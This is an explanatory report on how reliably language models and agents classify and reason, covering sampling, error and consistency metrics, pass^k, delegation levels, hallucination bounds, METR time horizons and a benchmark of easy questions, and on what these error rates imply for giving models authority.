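# How reliably language models classify and reason, and what their error rates mean for giving them control

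## What counts as an error, an inconsistency and a delegated decision

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. By doing this repeatedly, it can write essays, hold conversations, label items, answer yes-or-no questions and send commands to other software. A model that uses tools and takes actions over several steps is called an agent, and companies now use agents to write code, answer customers and update records. The strongest models of 2026 solve problems that most experts cannot, but they still sometimes put items in the wrong category, contradict themselves, or miss an easy question that they got right an hour earlier.

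How much an error matters depends on what happens to the answer. A clerk who reads a wrong label and discards it loses a few seconds, but the same label fed straight into a payment system or a machine's controls may do much more harm. Most of the usable evidence concerns structured tasks, whose answers have a fixed form that a grader can mark right or wrong, such as a label, a yes or no, or a choice from a list of permitted actions.

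### How a model arrives at an answer

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, and at each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A short formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the top-scoring token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

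Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example in which a customer asks for a refund and the model has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. At a temperature of 1, scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 give probabilities of 63.7% for looking up the order, 20.2% for escalating the case, 14.2% for asking a clarifying question and 1.9% for denying the request. Software that always takes the top token (greedy decoding, which users usually select by setting the temperature to zero) looks up the order every time. If the software instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, it denies the refund about once in fifty runs. The chance of a denial rises to 7.9% at a temperature of 2 and drops to 0.1% at 0.5.

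Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one early difference can change everything after it. In a chat, this may change only the wording, but an agent may run a different database query, which can change the outcome for the customer.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness but not the errors. If the wrong label has the highest score, greedy decoding returns it every time. Some run-to-run variation, meaning differences between a model's answers to the same input, also remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) showed that this happens because the changing load on a shared server slightly alters the rounding of the scores. The temperature setting is also often unavailable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that users cannot set the temperature of reasoning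 models, which write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer.

### Errors against a reference label

To count errors, a grader needs a reference label for each item, the label taken as correct for scoring. Experts usually set it. Suppose a model screens 1,000 refund claims for fraud, and the reference labels make 50 of them fraudulent and 950 honest. A confusion table sorts the results (the numbers are invented):

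| | Fraudulent by the reference label | Honest by the reference label |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the claim | 40 true positives | 38 false positives |
| Model passes the claim | 10 false negatives | 912 true negatives |

A false positive is an item that the model flagged but should have passed, and a false negative is an item that it passed but should have flagged. Both are misclassifications, and there are 48 of them here. Accuracy is the share of all items that the model labelled correctly, which is 952 out of 1,000, or 95.2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that the model was right to flag, which is 40 out of 78, or about 51%.

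The screen is 95.2% accurate, but nearly half of the claims it flags are not fraudulent, and it misses a fifth of the fraud. A screen that passed every claim unread would be 95.0% accurate. The gap between accuracy and precision arises because fraud is rare in the sample, and it widens as the category gets rarer. Readers can therefore learn little about either kind of mistake from accuracy alone, and the two kinds are seldom equally harmful.

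Reference labels can be wrong, sometimes often enough to change the result. Rabanser and colleagues report that an earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a widely used test of customer-service agents, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When they used only the other 26 tasks, the agents' measured accuracy rose considerably. The agents also looked less overconfident, since faulty keys no longer caused confident correct answers to be marked wrong. A published error rate therefore includes both the model's mistakes and the graders', and the graders' share is likely to grow as models improve.

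### Contradiction and error

A set of answers is logically consistent if all of them can be true together, whether or not they are actually true. Suppose we ask a model whether an invoice dates from before 1 March, and then whether it dates from 1 March or later. If it answers yes to both, we can tell that at least one answer is wrong without looking at the invoice. If it misreads a March date as a February one, it will answer yes and then no, which is consistent even though both answers are wrong.

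Contradictions therefore give a minimum error rate without reference labels. If a model contradicts itself on 6 of 100 such pairs of questions, at least 6 of its 200 answers must be wrong, so its error rate is at least 3%. The rate could still be 30%, because two consistent answers can both be wrong. For the same reason, finding no contradictions doesn't limit how high the error rate could be.

Likewise, if a model gives two answers to the same question that differ in substance, at least one is wrong. A difference in wording alone does not show an error. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say that for reasoning to be reliable, repeated runs must not contradict one another when the system claims certainty. They also set a stricter standard, under which a correct answer based on invalid reasoning counts as a failure. Tests of structured tasks rarely check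 the reasoning as well as the answer, so some of the successes they record are probably lucky.

A stricter score for linked questions is family consistency, the share of groups in which the model answers every question correctly. Despite its name, it measures both correctness and consistency. It also depends on how the errors are distributed across groups. For example, if a model gives 20 wrong answers across 100 groups of four questions, its accuracy is 95%. If each error is in a different group, family consistency is 80%. If the errors fill five groups completely, it is 95%, and the answers within each of those five groups may well be consistent with each other despite all being wrong.

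### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs of a task can be used to measure three success rates. Pass@1 is the chance that a model succeeds in one try, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, along with the customer-service test mentioned above, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. They argued that pass@k suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works, whereas a service that handles many customers has to succeed each time.

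For a task with success rate R and independent runs, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the two formulas:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − R)^k

pass^k = R^k

With R = 90% and k = 4, the same model on the same task has a pass@4 of 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, and a pass^4 of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The higher figure is useful in practice only if someone can tell which of the four attempts succeeded. This requires an independent check, which is a test of the output that does not rely on the model's own judgement, such as a validator that applies fixed rules.

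Nobody knows R, so testers estimate it. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Nine successes in ten runs give 126/210, or 60%, for k = 4. The gap between 60% and 66% shows how rough an estimate from ten runs is. The calculation also requires that runs do not affect one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) requires earlier attempts to leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. An agent that has already paid a refund cannot attempt the same task again until testers reset the database.

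### Two meanings of 90%

Results are usually averages over many tasks, and two quite different agents can have the same average. An agent with an average success rate of 90% over ten tasks might fail each task one time in ten, or it might always succeed at nine of them and always fail the tenth.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task fails one run in ten | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
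| Nine tasks always succeed, one always fails | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Before handing over work, a person should know whether the agent always fails the same task or fails every task occasionally. If it always fails one task in ten, a short trial will expose the problem, and the person can keep that task and give the agent the other nine. Retrying the task won't help, nor will taking a vote across several attempts. If the agent fails every task occasionally, no task is safe to hand over unsupervised, and a short trial misleads because a task that fails one run in ten will pass three test runs 73% of the time. A second attempt will usually fix the failure, provided some check detects it.

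Rabanser and colleagues also object that accuracy cannot separate an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They propose measuring outcome consistency as (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that always fails one task in ten and always passes the rest scores 1, while an agent that fails every task 10% of the time scores 0.64. The score doesn't distinguish consistent success from consistent failure, so it has to be read alongside accuracy.

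Real agents fall between the two patterns. The original τ-bench results, now only of historical interest, show how to interpret such a mixture. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run and about 25% in all eight of eight runs. If it had had the same 61% chance of solving every task, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or roughly 2%. The model must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others.

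Each task has to be run several times to see this. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents on business workflows, runs each of 507 tasks 20 times and calculates repeated success for each task before averaging across tasks. This is still unusual. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many studies report only pass@1, too often from a single run. One run is not enough to distinguish the two agents in the table.

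### Confidence and abstention

Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, which can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores have no discrimination and so don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

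Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to someone else, when confidence is low. Pan and colleagues count abstention as a success when the model lacks the grounds for a conclusion. A test that gives credit only for completed tasks counts it as a failure, so the same cautious model can score well in one study and badly in another.

### The steps of delegation

Delegating a decision involves more than assigning a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes the transfer of authority and responsibility in delegation. Authority matters most for error rates, meaning the actions that a system may take without a person approving each one.

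Engineers have graded such authority for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The levels of driving automation are a later example. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch. They treat the level as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent may have to ask before each action, while a weak one may run unattended on a narrow job.

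These levels grade human involvement, which leaves out whether anyone can undo the action. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, has four levels of involvement and lists reversibility as a risk factor of its own. Putting the two together gives four steps:

| Step | What happens | Example from the refund desk |
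|---|---|---|
| The model advises | A person decides and acts | The model labels a claim as suspicious |
| The model acts after approval | The model prepares an action and a person releases it | It drafts a rejection, and a clerk sends it |
| The model acts alone, reversibly | Nobody approves the action, but someone can undo it | It puts the claim on hold |
| The model acts alone, irreversibly | Nobody approves the action and nobody can undo it | It emails the rejection to the customer |

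Strictly speaking, a model has authority only from the third row on. The approval in the second row guards against errors only to the extent that the approver pays attention, and IMDA warns that people come to trust a capable agent too readily. The line between reversible and irreversible actions is also not always clear. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email and flagging a database entry as reversible, and sending the email and deleting the database as irreversible. But a hold on a claim is reversible only if somebody notices the mistake before the customer has missed the rent. With physical equipment, the last row can include a safety function, the part of a control system meant to prevent harm to people or equipment.

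One agent can be at several steps at once. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. So it is more useful to classify each kind of action than the agent as a whole, and each kind can have its own limit.

The fraud screen shows why an error rate should be judged together with the step the model performs. Its 38 false positives mean 38 unnecessary reviews if the model only advises. If the model holds claims by itself, 38 honest customers wait, and if it sends final rejections, they lose their money or have to fight for it. The confusion table is the same in all three cases. Rabanser and colleagues make the general point that a 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant but unacceptable in a system that works unattended, if the failures are unpredictable. Neither the model nor its score determines which error rates are tolerable at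 which step.

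## What theory says about error rates and how they add up

Some conclusions about error rates follow from a proof or from arithmetic, without testing any particular model. A proof about training gives a minimum rate of false statements for some models, and contradictions between answers give a minimum error rate for any model. Multiplying the chances of getting each step right shows how quickly small errors can spoil a long piece of work. Real systems only partly meet the assumptions behind these results.

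### From misclassification to false statements

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into a product that follows instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. The paper is mainly about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A model that only repeated its true training text would never hallucinate, but it would predict new text badly. To predict well, a model has to give some probability to statements it has never seen, and some of those are false.

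The proof connects this to a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then build a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors drawn at random from E, and label each item as valid or not. Nobody asks the model for its opinion. The label comes from the probability with which the model would generate the item: above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the item counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The result is an inequality:

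err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the base model is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the threshold rule misclassifies.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the statements above the threshold, and compare the total probability that the model gives them with their total share of the training text. The difference is δ.

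For each person's birthday, one date is correct and 364 are wrong. "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer, so the ratio |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the threshold rule mislabels 10% of the test items and δ is zero, at least 19% of the birthdays the model generates are wrong.

To prove the bound, suppose the rule wrongly accepts a fraction a of all the errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates them with total probability at least a. Suppose the rule also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a fraction b of the training text. Since the model is calibrated to within δ, it puts at least b − δ of its probability on statements below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of that is on valid statements, because there are |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, and the rest is on errors. Adding the two amounts of probability on errors gives err ≥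 a + b − |V|/|E| − δ. The two halves of the test are the same size, so err_iiv is (a + b)/2, which explains the factor of two.

The inequality is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If δ were not zero, multiplying all the above-threshold probabilities by some common factor would improve the model's fit to the training text. Once training has reached a local optimum, no such simple change can improve the fit.

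The minimum error rate depends on the kind of fact. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an earlier version of this result that doesn't cover prompts or "I don't know" answers. The exact bound subtracts several corrections, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. That correction is 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million, so the simple rule is a good guide only when N is very large.

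Other errors arise because the model is a poor fit for the task. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered "2" or "3". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### What the proof leaves open

For structured tasks, the inequality is less informative than it looks. A yes-or-no question has one right and one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the right-hand side can't rise meaningfully above zero. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions with C options, one correct answer and no abstention:

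err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model in the same family could reach at any threshold. With two options the factor is 1, and the theorem nearly reduces to the claim that models that can't separate right answers from wrong ones won't reliably give right ones. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't give the value of opt for a current model sorting refund claims.

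The bounds are also about base models, but people mostly use models after post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a program that has a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, makes no errors. The bound allows this because the program is badly calibrated as a model of text, so its δ is large. Post-training can likewise make a model less calibrated and more likely to abstain. The argument about rare facts has little bearing on errors such as misreading the date on an invoice the model has been given.

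Kalai and colleagues argue that errors survive post-training because the way developers grade models gives them an incentive to guess, which developers are free to change. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this grading. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A guess with probability q of being right then earns q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if q is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points.

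More abstract theory studies algorithms that see more and more examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections of languages, the error rate can shrink towards zero even though the errors never stop, and that for others, no algorithm succeeds at any error rate. These are constructed worst cases, and they don't imply any particular error rate for a commercial model.

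### What contradictions prove about error

The minimum error rate that follows from contradictions holds for any model, however its developers trained it. When the two questions are about a statement and its negation, a contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, and a consistent pair contains none or two. Let c be the share of pairs with contradictory answers and w the share with two wrong answers. The average error rate per question is then

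e = c/2 + w

Since w cannot be negative, e is at least c/2. The upper limit is 1 − c/2, which for most models excludes almost nothing.

The size of w depends on where the errors come from. If a model's errors on the two questions were independent, c would equal 2e(1 − e), and a contradiction rate of 6% would mean an error rate of 3.1%, just above the minimum of 3%. But systematic errors, such as the misread invoice date, tend to affect both answers at once, so the contradiction rate can seriously understate how often they occur. Making a model more consistent also doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, because a contradictory pair contains one error, and changing the correct answer to match the wrong one leaves two.

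The same reasoning works for larger groups. If a fraction f of groups of m questions contain at least one wrong answer, the average error rate per question is at least f/m. On one benchmark of logically linked questions, 39.7% of the five-question groups contained a wrong answer, so the average error rate was at least 39.7%/5, or 7.9%. The exact average can't be calculated from the 39.7% alone, because it also depends on how the errors were distributed. It was 9.6% if all questions were equally hard and the errors independent, and 39.7% if every answer in those groups was wrong.

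Even without reference labels, we can find a minimum number of mistakes in a model's answers to related questions. The true answers are consistent with each other, so the model has made at least as many mistakes as the fewest answers we would have to change to make its answers consistent. For example, if it says yes to two phrasings of a statement and to two phrasings of its negation, two answers are wrong. If ten runs of the same question give seven yeses and three noes, at least three are wrong.

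All this applies only to questions with definite answers. "Is this claim suspicious?" can reasonably get different answers on different days, and two wordings that look like opposites may both be false. The minimum is also an average over the questions the tester chose, so a tester who looks for difficult pairs will get a higher figure than ordinary use would give.

### Errors over many steps

An agent may need dozens of correct decisions in a row. If a job takes n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, the chance of success is pⁿ. This is the same formula as pass^k, with the steps of one job in place of repeated runs.

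| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent therefore needs to get about 99.99% of its steps right to complete 99% of hundred-step jobs. With the 7.9% error rate from the example above, it would get through ten steps without a mistake only 44% of the time.

An agent's success rate on an n-step job can be higher or lower than pⁿ, though people sometimes present pⁿ as an upper limit. If we know only that each step succeeds 99% of the time, the success rate for a hundred steps can be anything from 0% to 99%. It is 99% if all the failures fall on the same 1% of jobs, and 0% if every job has exactly one failure. For a given number of errors, the success rate is higher when errors lead to further errors, because they are then concentrated in fewer jobs and more jobs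 have none.

### Time horizons and the half-life of an agent

Long tasks can test whether failures build up in this way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually take much less time than people on the tasks they complete.

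Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of the early data. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task, which in survival analysis is a constant hazard. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope. With h as the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), and the longest task that the agent completes with probability p is

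t = h · log₂(1/p)

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), put the 50% horizon of public models at up to 27 hours. If the hazard rate is constant, a model that completes half of its 27-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting 8.7 hours (27 × 0.322) and 99% of tasks lasting 23 minutes (27 × 0.0145 hours).

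METR's 80% figures suggest that even this is too optimistic. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, found that it was roughly a fifth. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where a constant hazard would have given 44 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's March analysis (2026) gives about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, where a constant hazard would have given nearly four hours.

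Part of that gap may come from METR's method. The fitted curve is sensitive to noise in the human times, and METR thinks its 80% figures are probably too low and its 50% figures too high. But after a rough correction for the noise, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is still five to six times its 80% horizon under four ways of fitting the curve. If a ratio between five and ten also holds for the 27-hour model, its 80% horizon is between 2.7 and 5.4 hours.

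Ord has since given up the assumption. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's reanalysis, which fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data. This adds a parameter k to the formula, so that success becomes 0.5^((t/h)^k). If k is 1 the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6. For a given 50% horizon, this means better results on very long tasks and worse results on short ones:

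| Success rate | Horizon with constant hazard | Horizon with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The last row deserves very little trust. Ord notes that METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Where difficulty rises that slowly, a small change in reliability can move the horizon by a factor of ten.

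The 50% figures are rough too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The tasks behind that estimate include only 31 that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). According to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error in the human times could move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly affect their growth rate.

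METR's results on easy tasks matter more for decisions about control than the exact horizon does. METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. When its analyst replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5%, however short the task is. The idea came from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. If such a cap exists, the model can't reach 99.9% on even the shortest tasks, so cutting a job into smaller pieces won't make it that reliable on each piece.

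METR's results for individual tasks fit poorly with the idea that failures are random and can happen at any minute. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs of a task would all have ended the same way only 3% of the time. So a 50% success rate here mostly means that the model can do some of the tasks and not others.

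Differences in difficulty between tasks could also explain the falling hazard. If a model is nearly certain to fail some tasks and nearly certain to succeed at others, the first group lowers the success rate even at short lengths, and the second raises it at long lengths. The average curve then has a k below 1, even if no agent becomes more dependable during a task. METR's success rates don't show which explanation is right, because they record whether a run succeeded, not when it went wrong.

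It is also unclear how far the horizons apply to other work, because METR's tasks are well specified and a program can score them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal work with those that benchmark scores would predict from METR's chart. The predictions were 33 and 41 times too long. These ratios are uncertain, because the predictions are extrapolations and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, but the gap is large. METR also excludes work that splits into independent pieces, and counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Labeling a thousand claims is that kind of work, and pⁿ describes an agent's chance of getting them all right better than a time horizon does.

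### When agents repair their own mistakes

Agents can notice a mistake and fix it, in which case a wrong step no longer ruins the job. Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability ε and repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage. The chance of finishing n steps becomes

(1 − ε(1 − r))ⁿ

If a task has a hundred steps and a 1% error rate at each, repairing half of the errors raises the success rate from 37% to 61%, and repairing 90% of them raises it to 90%. Reaching a 99% success rate requires repairing 99% of them.

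Repair probably matters in practice. The published version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, credits the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR describes its typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. An agent that could never recover from a wrong step would rarely finish such a task. For this kind of work, multiplying the success rates of single steps greatly underestimates the agent's chance of finishing.

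But programming is an unusually favourable case, because the agent can see that something is wrong when a program crashes or fails a test. An agent that passes a fraudulent claim usually gets no such signal, because nothing in its later work depends on that answer. For errors of this kind, r is close to zero unless something outside the agent supplies the signal, such as a fixed rule, a second record of the same fact or a complaint from a customer. Asking the agent again helps only with errors that produce contradictory answers, not with the consistent errors counted in w.

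Repair can also introduce errors. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, and checking fixes 90% of those errors but also changes 1% of the correct steps into wrong ones. The error rate per step is then 0.1% plus 0.99%, or 1.09%, slightly worse than with no checking, and the success rate over a hundred steps falls from 37% to 33%. When most steps are already right, checking is worthwhile only if it rarely raises false alarms, or if the agent at least confirms a problem before changing anything.

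An agent must also correct an error before it takes any irreversible step. If it sends a wrong payment at step 40 and notices at step 60, it may not get the money back.

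## Experiments that repeat the same easy question

Theory can't tell us how often a current model gets an easy question wrong, but we can measure this directly by asking easy questions many times and counting the mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026, took this approach with 18 models and 544 questions that most people find simple. One question shows a photo and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

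### How the exam works

The questions come in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has a seed question and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The models answered each question six times and could not search the web or run code.

The main score, family pass^4, combines family consistency with pass^k. A family counts as passed only if the model gets 16 answers right: four attempts at each of the four questions. If the model's chances of answering the four questions correctly are p₁ to p₄, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing the family is

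(p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)⁴

and the score is the average over all families. A single mistake is costly. By the usual estimate of pass^k from repeated runs, a question with five right answers out of six has a pass^4 of 5/15, or one third, and this limits the whole family to one third as well.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%. On family pass^4, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

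Astra, the best model, gave a wrong answer 2.2% of the time, and in 7.6% of families it did not get all 16 answers right. Faisal misreads the second figure in writing that even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time. The same model would have scored lower on a test with eight variants and eight runs.

The two figures together also show that Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families. If it had had the same 2.2% chance of error on every answer, it would have passed only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the families, but it passed 92.4%. It failed about ten families, and if all its errors were in those ten, it got about 29% of its answers there wrong.

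Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than any of the top five models. Their family pass^4 score can't be calculated from single attempts. But the chance of getting all 16 answers right can't be higher than the chance of getting any given one right, so if the raters did no better on the variants than on the seeds, they would score at most about 91%.

### How the selection of questions affects the rates

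Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that models still fail. They defined 23 narrow skills from examples of elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media. They wrote new seed questions for each skill between May and June 2026 and tried them on five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each model answered each question four times, and a seed stayed in only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple and relatable, and that a failure would look absurd. This left 321 seeds, and the final exam has 136 families covering 20 of the skills.

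The exam therefore doesn't measure how often models fail easy questions in general. As a made-up example, suppose the team had discarded nine candidate questions for each one it kept, and that models never fail the discarded ones. An error rate of 2.2% on the exam would then be 0.22% across all the candidates. The real figure depends on how many easy questions the filter removed and on what we count as an easy question.

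The filter is fairly loose, though. With 20 attempts, a question that models get wrong only 1% of the time has an 18% chance of being included, and one that they get wrong 10% of the time has an 88% chance. This helps explain how models can score 97% on questions chosen because a model had failed them. Some of the tested models are also newer than those on the panel and may no longer make some of the same mistakes.

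Question selection also makes the ranking of companies less reliable. The panel had two models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI, so a question that only Google's models tend to get wrong had twice as many chances to be selected as one that only OpenAI's tend to get wrong. This may have helped Astra. With only 136 families, chance could also move Astra's score by four or five points in either direction.

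Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), these include misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helps much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols.

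A company that wants a model to read refund claims needs the text-only results rather than the combined score. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image and 228 (42%) are text only. Perception errors need an image, so text questions can account for at most 27% of the wrong answers. Across the 18 models, the error rate on text was therefore at most about two thirds of the overall rate and at most about half the rate on images. If Astra's errors were divided in the same way, its error rate on text would be at most 1.4%. But weaker models made most of the mistakes in the pooled data, so Astra's errors may be divided differently.

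Even a 1.4% error rate would be high for questions this simple if a system had to answer thousands of them without checks. But that rate would be for questions chosen because they are hard for models, and answered without tools. A deployed system would often have access to a program that can count the letters in a word without error.

### Why the same input can give different answers

Part of the variation between runs comes from the random choice of tokens, which users can sometimes turn off. The rest comes from rounding. Computers round the results of most calculations to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In an extreme example from a discussion of the work by Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰ after rounding, and subtracting 10²⁰ then leaves 0. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

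Willison (2025) quotes an argument that, when a model processes a text, usually no operation's result depends on which of the graphics chip's parallel units finishes first. If the server processed exactly the same group of requests again, it would get exactly the same scores. This contradicts a common explanation for varying scores, which was that the units finish in an unpredictable order, so the chip adds numbers in a different order each time.

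In practice the group changes, because a server combines requests from many users into a batch whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. Someone who sends the same request twice may get slightly different scores because other people sent more requests the second time. This happens on other kinds of processor as well as on graphics chips.

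A tiny difference in the scores usually has no effect. It matters when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, because the software may then pick the other one and continue from there. Such a tie can happen at any token in a long answer but only once in a one-word label. However, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives its label, and a different choice at any of them could change the text that follows.

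To measure the effect, Thinking Machines ran the same request 1,000 times with the temperature at zero and got 80 different outputs. They then rewrote the parts of the software that do the sums, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. After this, all 1,000 outputs were identical, but the model ran somewhat slower.

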